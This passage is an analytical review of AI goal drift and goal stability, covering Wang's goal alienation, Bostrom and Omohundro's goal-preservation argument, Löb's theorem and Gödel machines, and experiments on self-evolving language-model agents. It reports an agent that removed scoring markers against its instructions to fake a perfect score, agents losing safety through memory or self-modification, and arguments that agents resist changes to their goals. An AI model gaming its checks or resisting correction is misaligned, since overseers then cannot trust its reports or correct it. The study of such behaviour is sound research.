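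The system then stops treating B as only a means to A. Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives two reasons. Remembering where every goal came from, and checking the connection each time, takes more memory and time than the system has. A derived goal is also often worth keeping after its parent lapses, because it may serve other goals. So B competes for the system's attention independently of A, and achieving B may eventually be unrelated to A or even prevent it. Wang calls this "goal alienation". He takes the idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1937 work on the "functional autonomy" of human motives, and he sees it in people who make art or play games just for fun, whatever purpose these activities once served.

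Designers choose a system's original goals, but its derived goals also depend on its experience, and Wang considers it practically impossible to control all of that experience.

Suppose the household robot sees the two-year-old wander out of the back door towards the road one evening. Its given goal is to keep the household well. It comes to believe that the child is safe when the back door is locked, and derives the goal of keeping the door locked in the evening. This works for nearly three weeks, until a fire in the hall blocks the front door. The mother unlocks the back door and runs to fetch the child, and the robot locks the door again.

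NARS shows how old evidence can outweigh a new situation. Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, describe how it gives each event a frequency *f*, the share of the evidence in favour of bringing the event about, and a confidence *c*, which approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. It combines them into an expected desirability

*d* = *c*(*f* − 0.5) + 0.5

and pursues the event if *d* is above a threshold. Suppose that confidence after *n* observations is *n*/(*n* + 1) and that all observations count equally. After 19 good evenings, *f* is 1, *c* is 0.95 and *d* is 0.975. The fire adds one observation against locking the door, which lowers *d* only to about 0.93. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot still locks it. Its makers could give a fire much more weight than an ordinary evening, or discount old evidence, but they would have to anticipate the kind of situation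 in which this matters.

The example shows that alienation can be dangerous, but not how often it will be. Wang thinks alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system, though he denies that AI must therefore get out of control. NARS has partial remedies. Hahm and colleagues note that users can re-enter a system's initial goals periodically so that it doesn't lose them, and that NARS keeps a limited record of where its goals came from. Re-entering "keep the household well" every morning would keep that goal strong, but it would not remove the goal of locking the door. The makers could also let derived goals expire unless the robot derives them again. Wang objects that rechecking takes too many resources and discards goals that are still useful, but the makers could recheck only the goals that involve locks, heat or blades.

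### Harm from ignorance

Wang also makes an argument that doesn't depend on changing goals. He told Muehlhauser that even if people agreed on an AI's goals and could enforce them, the AI could still cause damage simply because it did not know enough about a novel situation. During a power cut in January, the robot might bring the charcoal barbecue indoors to keep the child warm. The family would want it to have that goal, but it has never learned that burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide.

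This argument is harder to answer than the one from goal alienation, because no goal has drifted and there is nothing to restore. Wang concludes that building logic or probability theory into the design cannot help much. Logic can prove theorems, but a machine's safety in the world is an empirical question, so the most anyone can have is strong evidence.

He is right about unconditional proofs of good outcomes. However, a theorem relative to a world model is conditional on that model, and people have to find out by observation how well the model fits. For the barbecue, the model would need to include carbon monoxide. The makers can include it because they know about it, even if the robot doesn't. But they can't include what they don't know about, and this limits what they can prove about any machine that acts in the world, including one that never learns.

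### Whether safety and intelligence exclude each other

Wang accepts that designers might be able to guarantee safety by fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources, but he says the system would then be like an ordinary computer and not intelligent. In his book, he makes a narrower version of this argument about a system that derives only goals it can prove consistent with its original ones. He says it would do just what its users literally asked, but it would not be intelligent either.

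Part of this follows from Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources. Under that definition, a system with fixed knowledge can't be intelligent, however well it performs. Muehlhauser instead defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to shape the world according to one's preferences, as he and Anna Salamon had in a paper of their own. AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, is intelligent by this definition but not by Wang's, because it is defined without the limits on knowledge and computing that he thinks essential. Neither definition settles whether a household robot would be safe. If a machine with fixed knowledge kept the household well, the family would have little reason to care whether it met Wang's definition.

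The definition depends on the factual claim that a machine with fixed knowledge could not cope with homes its makers had never seen. This is plausible for a household robot, which has to learn where things are and who lives there. Language models with frozen weights are a less clear case, because they handle many requests that nobody anticipated but also adapt to the text of a conversation. Wang could therefore answer that their knowledge is not entirely fixed.

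The narrower version also has some merit. To prove that locking the door serves the household, the robot would need beliefs about doors and children that could not turn out false, and it has none. If it had to prove that every derived goal was useful, it would derive almost no goals. But its makers can settle for a weaker guarantee. A governor of the kind Jilk describes could block any command to lock a door while the smoke alarm is sounding, whatever goals the robot has formed. The robot could still learn, so Wang's two options are not the only ones.

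The first option, an agent with fixed goals, knowledge and resources, is also less safe than Wang allows. A robotic lawnmower whose program never changes can still run over a hedgehog, because the garden around it can change. Keeping these fixed makes it easier to prove things about the agent's commands, but proving what will happen to hedgehogs still requires a model of the garden.

### Why an agent might protect its final goals

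Muehlhauser agreed with Wang that an AGI's derived goals would change with experience and that nobody could predict its behaviour exactly. He also granted that Friendly AI "looks impossible right now", but added that problems often look that way before someone has a few key insights. He disputed Wang's claim that experience would also change the agent's final goals.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goal, whatever that goal is. If it still has the goal in the future, it is more likely to act in ways that achieve it. Bostrom limits the argument to final goals because an intelligent agent will routinely revise its derived goals as it learns what works.

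Suppose an agent has a utility function *U* and could replace it with another, *V*. It decides while it still has *U*, so it judges both options by the expected value of *U*. A future self that pursues *V* will normally do worse by *U*, so the agent will refuse the change even if it would be satisfied afterwards. Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of an agent that loves books and is given the goal of burning them by a malicious arsonist. The robot would have the same kind of reason to refuse an update that replaced "keep the household well" with "keep the house tidy", because it could foresee that the house would be tidy but the child would go unfed.

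Omohundro lists three exceptions to an agent's tendency to preserve its goals: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, one that takes up so much memory that deleting rarely used parts is worthwhile, and a conflict in which the agent gains by visibly acquiring a desire for retribution, because this deters attackers. Bostrom adds that an agent may want to have different values, such as compassion, and that others may have preferences about its goals which it has reason to satisfy. He also notes that people often let their values change willingly. For example, someone who doesn't much care for children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and, in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), says that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Because the tendency to preserve goals has known exceptions, it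 can support a prediction that an agent will keep its goals, but it can't prove that the agent will.

Muehlhauser infers that if an agent's final goal is stable, one can predict the outcome it will work toward, even if one can't predict its actions. His example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros.* in under half an hour. One can be fairly confident that it will succeed without knowing which buttons it will press, and more confident the more knowledge and resources it has.

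If this reply is right, a capable robot whose final goal is the household's welfare would see that the locked door now endangers the family and would open it. Wang thinks that derived goals drift from the goals they came from because the agent lacks the time and memory to keep checking them. So the disagreement is partly about how much checking an agent can do. A robot could hardly test thousands of derived goals against all their consequences, but before turning a key it might well have time to consider whether anyone needs to get out. More computing power would help with this checking, but the robot would still need to learn about carbon monoxide some other way.

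Muehlhauser worried that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent machine goals that match what people want, and that a machine that reliably protects its final goal will also protect a badly chosen one. If he is right, designers have more reason to worry about choosing the wrong goal at the start than about the goal drifting later.

### Agents with no separate final goal

The argument for goal preservation assumes that the agent has a final goal distinct from its derived goals and can tell them apart. Bostrom explicitly makes a related assumption when he says that one can predict an agent's behaviour from the goal its designers intended, provided that they can build a goal system that stably pursues that goal.

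NARS has no such arrangement. Its original goals compete with the goals it derives from them, and according to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the dominant goal at any moment need not be an original one and will not stay dominant forever. Wang's terms "original" and "derivative" describe where a goal came from, while "final" and "derived", as Muehlhauser and Bostrom use them, describe why the agent holds it. When the robot forgets why it locks the door but still does it, the goal is still derivative in Wang's sense but has become final in Bostrom's. Muehlhauser's concession that only derived goals change does not cover a derived goal that becomes final.

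An agent like this may have a reason to preserve its goals after they have already drifted. After six months the robot's goals might include the household's welfare, a locked door, a full battery and an undisturbed cupboard, each with some weight. If it then becomes able to protect its goals, by Bostrom's argument it has a reason to protect this mixture rather than the single goal it had on delivery. Its makers would want it to have that ability before its goals drift.

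Much drift also happens without any decision. An agent can refuse a change it foresees, such as an update, but when a goal gains a little weight every evening, the agent never decides whether to accept the change. To stop this drift, it would need an accurate description of its own goals and a way to notice them changing. In the discussion section of his 2012 paper, Wang raises a similar doubt about Yudkowsky's hope for AI with knowably stable goals. He objects that only an axiomatic system with unlimited resources could be assumed to know the consequences of its actions accurately.

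Omohundro expects self-improving systems to end up with an explicit utility function, even if their goals are at first only implicit in their code. An agent that can reason about its future will realise that later versions of itself will make further changes, so it should state its present goals clearly if it wants those changes to serve them. Inconsistent preferences are also wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off.

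Even if Omohundro is right, an agent can make an implicit goal explicit in more than one way. The robot has locked the door on 19 evenings. "Keep the door locked", "keep the child indoors" and "keep the family safe" all fit this record, but they would require different actions in a fire. Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect the robot to choose the description its makers would have chosen. The pressure towards consistency may also be weak. Bostrom observes that agents who do not expect to meet a clever bookmaker lose little by having incoherent probabilities and save themselves some effort.

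Wang sees some safety in having many goals. He accepts that a system will very likely derive goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, as Omohundro predicts, but a system with other goals need not pursue these at all costs. He recommends preventing the derived goals from becoming dominant, as most people do with their own ambitions, rather than preventing them from forming. This gives no guarantee, however, because the relative weights of the goals depend on experience, which designers cannot fully control.

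### Learned motives and shifting concepts

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), including Jilk, examine the same problem in systems modelled on the brain. When an outcome satisfies a mammal's need, such as hunger, the release of dopamine strengthens the actions that led to that outcome. Anything that reliably predicts such an outcome then becomes rewarding too. This is how people come to want money, which doesn't itself satisfy hunger, and how some come to want to collect stamps. Herd and colleagues call changes of this kind "motivation drift".

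One remedy is to hold the agent's goals constant. The agent would never treat a predictor of reward as valuable in itself, and would instead work out the whole chain from each action to the goal every time. Herd and colleagues think that this leads to a different problem, "representation drift", in which the goal stays the same but the agent's understanding of its terms changes. Someone who believes in protecting pets will start protecting cows if their concept of a pet expands to include them. Similarly, if the robot's concept of the household grows to include mice, it may start feeding them.

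This is also a problem for Muehlhauser's reply. An agent may preserve its final goal and still act on it differently after learning more. Bostrom notes that an agent may translate its goal into new concepts when its picture of the world changes. But the agent has to decide what counts as a faithful translation of "household" or "well", and it may decide differently from its makers.

Learned motives can soften this problem. Herd and colleagues borrow another researcher's example of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. They suggest that long association with the religious goal has made helping valuable in itself, so it survives the loss of its original justification. Here, the same mechanism that detached the robot's lock from the family's safety provides stability. Wang, too, thinks that alienation produces many of the things people admire in one another.

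Designers therefore face a trade-off. Fixed goals avoid motivation drift, but the agent may seriously misinterpret them as it learns. Brain-like motives reduce that risk, but they change over time and may make the agent more inclined to tamper with its own reward system. Herd and colleagues find the brain-like approach attractive partly because they think most people would use great power benevolently. They argue from neuroscience and examples, without their own experiments, and say their analysis allows no certain conclusion. But if they are right about the trade-off, a goal's effects can change even when its wording stays fixed.

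### Experiments on drift

Most of the recent experiments are on language models, which have no bodies and usually learn in ways their developers choose. These experiments can still show whether learning changes goals or values in the way Wang expects.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. At intervals during training, four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answered 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic. Training one Llama model on real conversations between people and chatbots raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Training the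 same model on synthetic instructions instead hardly raised that probability, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

That one starting model can acquire different values from different data fits Wang's claim that experience matters as much as design. The timing fits less well with his picture of goals that change constantly. Later training on people's preferences usually altered the opinions much less, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets often expressed nearly the same values, which gave the models little reason to change. When they built a dataset with a clear contrast, the values did move. How much a model drifts thus depends on what it learns, and not just on the fact that it goes on learning. (Opinions in answers to questions are also not the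 same as goals that guide action.)

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from their own activity, which is closer to the robot's situation. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems for three rounds, summarising strategies from its earlier attempts into a memory. The model's weights did not change, but with its memory the agent refused only 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In a separate test, two smaller models trained for 200 steps on coding tasks they had set themselves. Their safety, measured every ten steps, declined gradually.

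An agent can refuse fewer requests without having new goals. It may have lost a habit, or a context full of coding advice may have made every request look like a coding problem. Another experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer to goal derivation. They wrote 40 cases in which a memory of past successes suggested a shortcut that would harm the user or the business. In one, a medical agent whose earlier patients had responded well to reassurance told someone with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this happens. The agent stores the behaviour that earned good feedback and retrieves it in situations that look similar, which turns a local success into a general strategy. This closely resembles the example of the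 robot and its lock. But the researchers chose the memories to be misleading, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often agents will mislead themselves. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, counts both self-training and accumulated memory among the risks for robots, where a wrong shortcut has physical effects.

Engineers now call Wang's problem "goal drift", which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested for something close to this in a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model to minimise emissions for the first 16 or 32 steps as a means to its real goal of maximising profit, and to return to that goal once it had passed a stated threshold. Because no green shares were profitable, the researchers could measure drift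 as the proportion of the budget in the wrong shares, from 0 to 1, when the model had invested everything.

Most of the newer models tested, which date from 2025, recognised when to switch and showed little drift in the next ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. In a harder version, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, ran the fund for the first phase and ten more steps before another model took over with the full history in its context. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but left the existing money in green ones.

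The models' weights were frozen throughout, so the drift came from the text of the history, and deleting that text would have removed it. Some of the drift may also have come from a misunderstanding. In a related test, GPT-5-mini had trouble sticking to the profit goal until Menon and colleagues spelled out that the budget included shares it already held. It then did so consistently. The result still complicates Muehlhauser's reply, because these agents had a separate final goal stated plainly at the top of their instructions, and many of them could identify it correctly while failing to carry it out. Models that reason before answering did tend to resist pressure better than those that don't, as Muehlhauser would expect of more capable agents. But in the same tests, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically worked out what it was supposed to do and then struggled to do it.

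## Whether an agent that rewrites itself can be proved to keep its goals

Unlike gradual drift, a deliberate rewrite can be checked before it takes effect. Suppose the household robot has written itself a new planner that works out its chores in half the time. Before installing it, the robot, or a checker its makers built in, has to decide whether the new version will still look after the household. The new version will later write its own replacement, so the answer also has to cover versions that nobody has written yet.

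### A budget for risk

If each rewrite carries an independent 0.1% risk of changing a robot's goals, only about 37% of robots still have their original goals after 1,000 rewrites. Makers can keep the total risk below a limit *d* by allowing a risk of at most *d*/2 at the first rewrite and halving the allowance at each later one. The limit holds even if the failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the individual chances.

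Testing soon becomes impractical as a way to keep within such a budget. If *d* is 1%, the twentieth rewrite may carry a risk of only about one in 100 million. To be 95% confident of that, the makers would need about 300 million trials without a failure. If they know there will be exactly 1,000 rewrites, they can allow each one a risk of 0.001%, but that still requires 300,000 trials per rewrite. They could perhaps run that many in a simulator, but it would hardly be practical in real kitchens.

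If the axioms are true and the proof checker works, every rewrite with a proof of safety is safe, however many there are. The makers therefore take one risk, on the axioms and the checker, instead of a new one with each rewrite. This is the main attraction of an agent that proves its successors safe.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). It runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for a piece of code, *switchprog*, and a proof of the "target theorem".

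*u*(run *switchprog* now) > *u*(keep searching),

where *u* is typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. When it finds both, the machine runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite almost any of its software, including the proof searcher.

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching now is better than continuing to search. Because this proof accounts for better rewrites the machine might find later, Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Bostrom and Omohundro predict that capable agents will tend to reason this way, whereas a Gödel machine must do so before every rewrite.

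To prove anything about its future, the machine needs several kinds of axioms. Hardware axioms state how each step of computation changes its memory. Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and physical action, and specify which inputs count as reward or punishment, such as the signal a robot receives when it bumps into an obstacle. Other axioms describe the machine's initial software, its utility function and ordinary mathematics, including probability theory. Environment axioms limit how the world may respond to the machine's actions. They can be as loose as requiring only that the world follow some computable probability distribution, or as strict as requiring it to be completely predictable. A loose environment axiom is more likely to be true of a real house, but the robot can prove less from it.

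Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction, but his argument also needs them to be true. Suppose one axiom about the environment is that the kitchen floor is always dry. This may contradict nothing else, yet the robot could use it to prove that deleting its routine for detecting wet floors would save time. It could then slip on a wet floor. A Gödel machine therefore offers, at best, a guarantee that depends on its world model being true. That model includes the machine's own hardware, and Schmidhuber grants that because physical hardware makes errors, a realistic machine would have "no such thing as a certain theorem", only statements that are true with some probability.

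The machine also preserves only the formal goal. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which a machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In such an environment, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and still satisfy its utility function. Yudkowsky's example of an agent that provably maximises its reward channel shows the same difficulty.

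### Löb's theorem and a successor's proofs

The new version of a Gödel machine will usually go on acting on proofs, which causes a problem in logic. Let *T* be a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms can be listed mechanically. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only for those statements φ that it already proves, so *T* cannot prove that it is reliable for every statement.

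A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Add to *T* the axiom that φ is false. The enlarged system proves that *T* does not prove φ. But if *T* does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" cannot cause a contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. "φ is false" therefore contradicts *T*, which means *T* proves φ.

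In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest case, a robot takes an action only if it can prove in a formal theory *T* that the action is safe. It considers installing a faster version of itself that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. The robot knows that the new version will perform an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe. To conclude that *b* is safe, it needs the principle that if *T* proves *b* safe, then *b* is safe. By Löb's theorem, it has this principle only for actions that *T* already proves safe. Because of this "Löbian obstacle", the robot would have to prove its successor's actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

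It seems to affect the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber responds to the worry that later changes might be destructive by saying that the machine makes its first change only if it can prove that the change is useful for all future ones. He suggests that this would be easy to prove for a change that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. But a faster search is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the obvious way to prove that is to assume that whatever the system proves is true. Restricting the machine to short proofs does not automatically help, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

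One remedy is to give each version a weaker formal system than the version that built it. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ with the added principle that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent using *T*₁₀₀₀ can then trust a successor using *T*₉₉₉, which can trust one using *T*₉₉₈, and so on down to *T*₀. The agent using *T*₀ can trust no successor in this way. The makers must therefore choose the maximum number of generations in advance, and each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the rewriting is meant to improve the agent.

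Alternatively, the makers could require every version to take only actions that *T* proves safe, and to hand over only to a version that *T* proves will follow the same rule. Whether a program follows the rule depends on what its code checks before it acts, so *T* can often prove that it does without assuming its own reliability. Makers who believe what *T* proves can then conclude, one version after another, that the whole line is safe, even though no robot in the line can prove it.

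In this arrangement, the robot follows the rule because its makers built it in. The robot may be unable to show that the rule serves its goals, so if it can change the rule, it may have no reason to keep it. Goertzel also doubts that fixed parts will constrain an advanced system. He expects its adaptable parts to find ways around them, and the system to ask, bribe or bargain with others to change them. This prediction doesn't refute the makers' proof, but the proof assumes that nobody replaces the checker.

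A third approach is to stop asking for certainty. Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from being 99.9% confident that *T* is reliable. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. The paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything.

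Such agents also need probabilities for mathematical statements they have not yet proved or refuted. Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, assigns these probabilities and, in the long run, treats its own later ones as reliable. However, its guarantees mostly concern its behaviour in the limit, so the family cannot use them to work out how far off the robot's probabilities may be next Tuesday. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

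How confident the robot can remain after many rewrites depends on the source of its doubt. If the 0.1% is a doubt about whether *T* is reliable, it is the same doubt every time, and the robot can still be 99.9% confident after 1,000 rewrites. If each rewrite brings a new, independent 0.1% doubt, its confidence falls to 37% over the same 1,000 rewrites.

### Goals about changing goals

Goertzel tries to keep goals stable without asking the agent to prove that its successors are safe. He would give it a "metagoal", a goal about how its other goals may change. One kind of metagoal directs the agent towards a state where its main goals stay nearly the same as it keeps modifying itself. The other lets these goals change, but only gradually.

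He describes a system by a probability distribution over its possible states during some period, and its development by a function *F* that turns the distribution for one period into the distribution for the next. A distribution *x* is a fixed point if *F*(*x*) = *x*, which means that the overall pattern of behaviour, including the goals, no longer changes. His first tool for reaching such a point is the contraction mapping theorem. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be a measure of the distance between two distributions. *F* is a contraction if there is a number *c* below 1 such that

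*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*)

for every *x* and *y*. If the space of distributions is complete, which roughly means that it has no gaps, *F* has exactly one fixed point, and applying *F* repeatedly leads there from any starting point. If *c* is 0.9, the distance to the fixed point falls below 1% of its original value after 44 steps.

The makers choose the starting goals, so it is awkward that these make no difference to the result. If the same contraction *F* governs two robots, one that starts with the goal of keeping the household well and one that starts with the goal of keeping the house tidy, both end up with the same goals. An *F* that turns every robot into one that cares only about its battery is also a contraction. The makers would therefore have to show both that *F* is a contraction and that its fixed point is one they want. Since *F* includes the effects of everything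 that happens in the house, showing that it is a contraction again requires a model of the house. Goertzel also considers versions of the theorem for random processes, in which the distance has to shrink only on average.

He also uses Schauder's theorem for gradual goal change. It requires only that *F* is continuous and maps a non-empty, convex and compact set into itself. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and compact, roughly, if finitely many points can approximate the whole set. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but there may be several, and the system need not approach any of them. For any chosen ε, constructive versions of the theorem give a way to find a point that *F* moves by less than ε. This is weak stability, because a system that moves by just under ε with every rewrite may have moved by nearly 1,000ε after 1,000 rewrites.

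In the most flexible version of each metagoal, the system may also gradually revise the metagoal and the measure of distance. It could then come to count a large change in its goals as a small one. Goertzel says he only roughly sketches the proofs, and that his approach is unlikely to give the absolute guarantees some people want. He hopes metagoals will strongly bias a system towards its creators' guidelines.

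Bill Hibbard's self-modelling agents offer another alternative to formal proof. Such an agent learns a model of its own calculations of future value and uses that model to choose actions. This may help the agent judge a change to itself that it could not fully analyse, but a model learned from the past may be wrong about a version of the agent that has never run.

### Accepting changes on evidence

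In 2016 Schmidhuber, Bas Steunebrink and Kristinn Thórisson proposed a very different approach, "experience-based AI", in which a system judges changes to itself by experience instead of formal proof, and people guide its growth through education. A precursor was Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm", described in the 2003 paper, which periodically undoes self-modifications that have not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. At the time, he considered it much less powerful in theory than the Gödel machine, because it measures only the usefulness of past changes.

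Language models have made this approach practical. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, may help one coding agent and hinder another. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model with frozen weights and Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analyses the records of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

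After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Progress soon slowed when one unchanging agent wrote all the changes. It was also slower when the researchers dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, because a bad change then made later improvements harder. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench included two versions that scored worse than their parents, and a rule that accepts only proven improvements might have rejected both.

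These tests measured programming skill only roughly. Most agents faced no more than 60 problems, so an agent that can solve half of such problems will often score anywhere between about 37% and 63%. The tests did not measure whether an agent kept any goal other than solving the problems. The researchers monitored the agents in sealed-off environments and found no harmful behaviour. The agents could not change the archive or how the system selected from it, so people kept control over that part of the process.

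A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how a test can give a misleading score. The language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its result as if it had run the command. The researchers asked the system to fix this fault and scored each agent from 0 to 2. Their scoring program relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had made up the tool use. In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by making real progress. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had removed the markers, against its instructions, so the scoring program could no longer detect the fault. These agents could not see the scoring program while they changed their code, and this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see it.

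The highest-scoring version had not solved the problem, but a system that selects parents by score would be more likely to choose it. Requiring a proof would not necessarily have prevented this, because if the theorem to be proved had been about the score, the machine could have proved that removing the markers would raise the score.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two related systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a whole line of related agents. Assessing a whole line is closer to what a safety test would need, because a version that behaves well may still produce a bad successor.

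Shao and colleagues, whose coding agent refused fewer harmful requests once it had a memory of past work, also measured safety after other kinds of self-change. In one test, a program spent 20 rounds improving the way a coding agent organised its work. The final version made three separate attempts at a task and then chose the best one, a change that an inspector would have had little reason to reject. The agent then refused only 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%, and the share that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The step that chose between attempts tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

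They also tested how well agents recognise bad additions to themselves. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools for their own use. None of the six models, which date from 2024 and 2025, refused more than 7.28% of the samples. When the researchers told the most careful model to check first whether the project was safe, it refused 69%. That is a large improvement, but the model still accepted nearly a third of the malicious samples, which makes it a poor judge of its own upgrades.

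Other remedies also helped only partly. After one model had trained itself, a short round of safety training raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Reminding the agent with a memory that its memories were references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, but the rate had been 99.4% before it had any memories. Safety could also decline suddenly. A simulated service agent was stable for 50 rounds, so a test at that point would have missed the sharp deterioration that followed by round 60, after a customer gave it a high rating for an unjustified refund.

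The process that selected changes did not reward safety in any of these cases. The results are good evidence that an agent can lose a property nobody is measuring while it improves at something else. They do not show that safety would still decline if the makers rejected every change that reduced it. Zhang and colleagues suggest the milder measure of including safety among the criteria their system uses to evaluate its agents.

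### A claimed impossibility for isolated agents

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*. They say they have proved that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated from people and stay safe at the same time. In each round of their model, the agents produce *N* pieces of text, which they may filter. Each agent then trains to become as likely as possible to produce the texts that remain. Isolation means that no new information about human values enters after the start.

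If an agent produces a certain kind of safe answer only once in 1,000 times, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 texts will contain none. Wang and colleagues assume that if the sample contains no similar text either, training on that sample tends to make this kind of answer even rarer. Over many rounds it may disappear.

The argument is plausible, but it proves less than the paper claims. The theorem assumes that the agents already produce some important safe answers very rarely, and it does not show that every society reaches that stage. A kind of answer that makes up 1% of the output will almost never be missing from 1,000 texts. The information-theoretic part shows only that an isolated system cannot gain information about human values, so the system might still never lose any. The final corollary is only that isolated systems "typically" degrade.

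Wang and colleagues measure safety by how closely the agents' outputs match an ideal distribution, which includes the right proportions of all the different safe answers. By this measure, an agent that answers every question with "please ask a doctor" is extremely unsafe, because it never gives any of the other answers. Such an agent would be useless, but it would not give anyone dangerous instructions. Because losing variety counts as losing safety, the theorem does not establish that agents will become harmful. It also does not rule out a fixed filter that blocks dangerous text. Wang and colleagues recommend a verifier with hard-coded rules, which they count as external to the system.

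Wang and colleagues' experiments are more modest than their theorem. Agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, evolved for 20 rounds, either by training on questions they set one another or by storing summaries of their conversations. The researchers then attacked them with 50 harmful requests designed to get past their safety training. In the agents that trained themselves, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and both kinds of agent became less truthful. The answers to these attacks were already fairly harmful before the agents evolved, and 20 rounds cannot show that a decline is irreversible. The examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, include agents founding a religion about lobsters, but the researchers selected these cases and did not measure how common they were.

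One of their remedies is to compare the agents with the original model at intervals and restore an earlier version if they have drifted too far. If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of spoiling the goals, the chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites without a failure is about 37%. If a check catches 99% of the spoiled versions before they do any harm, the chance of getting through without an undetected failure rises to about 99%.

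None of the self-modifying agents in these experiments has a body. When one of Zhang and colleagues' agents breaks its own code, the system discards it, and the damage stays inside a sealed-off environment. The household robot's makers can restore its old planner just as easily, but they cannot undo the burn if the robot has already spilled boiling water on the child while using the new one.

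## Proofs about a body acting in the physical world

A governor proven correct can keep a robot's commands within its rules, but whether boiling water reaches a child also depends on the kettle, the floor and where the child is standing. Jilk's theorem about verification concerns only commands, but Jilk also makes a separate argument about outcomes, which applies to any agent that acts in the physical world.

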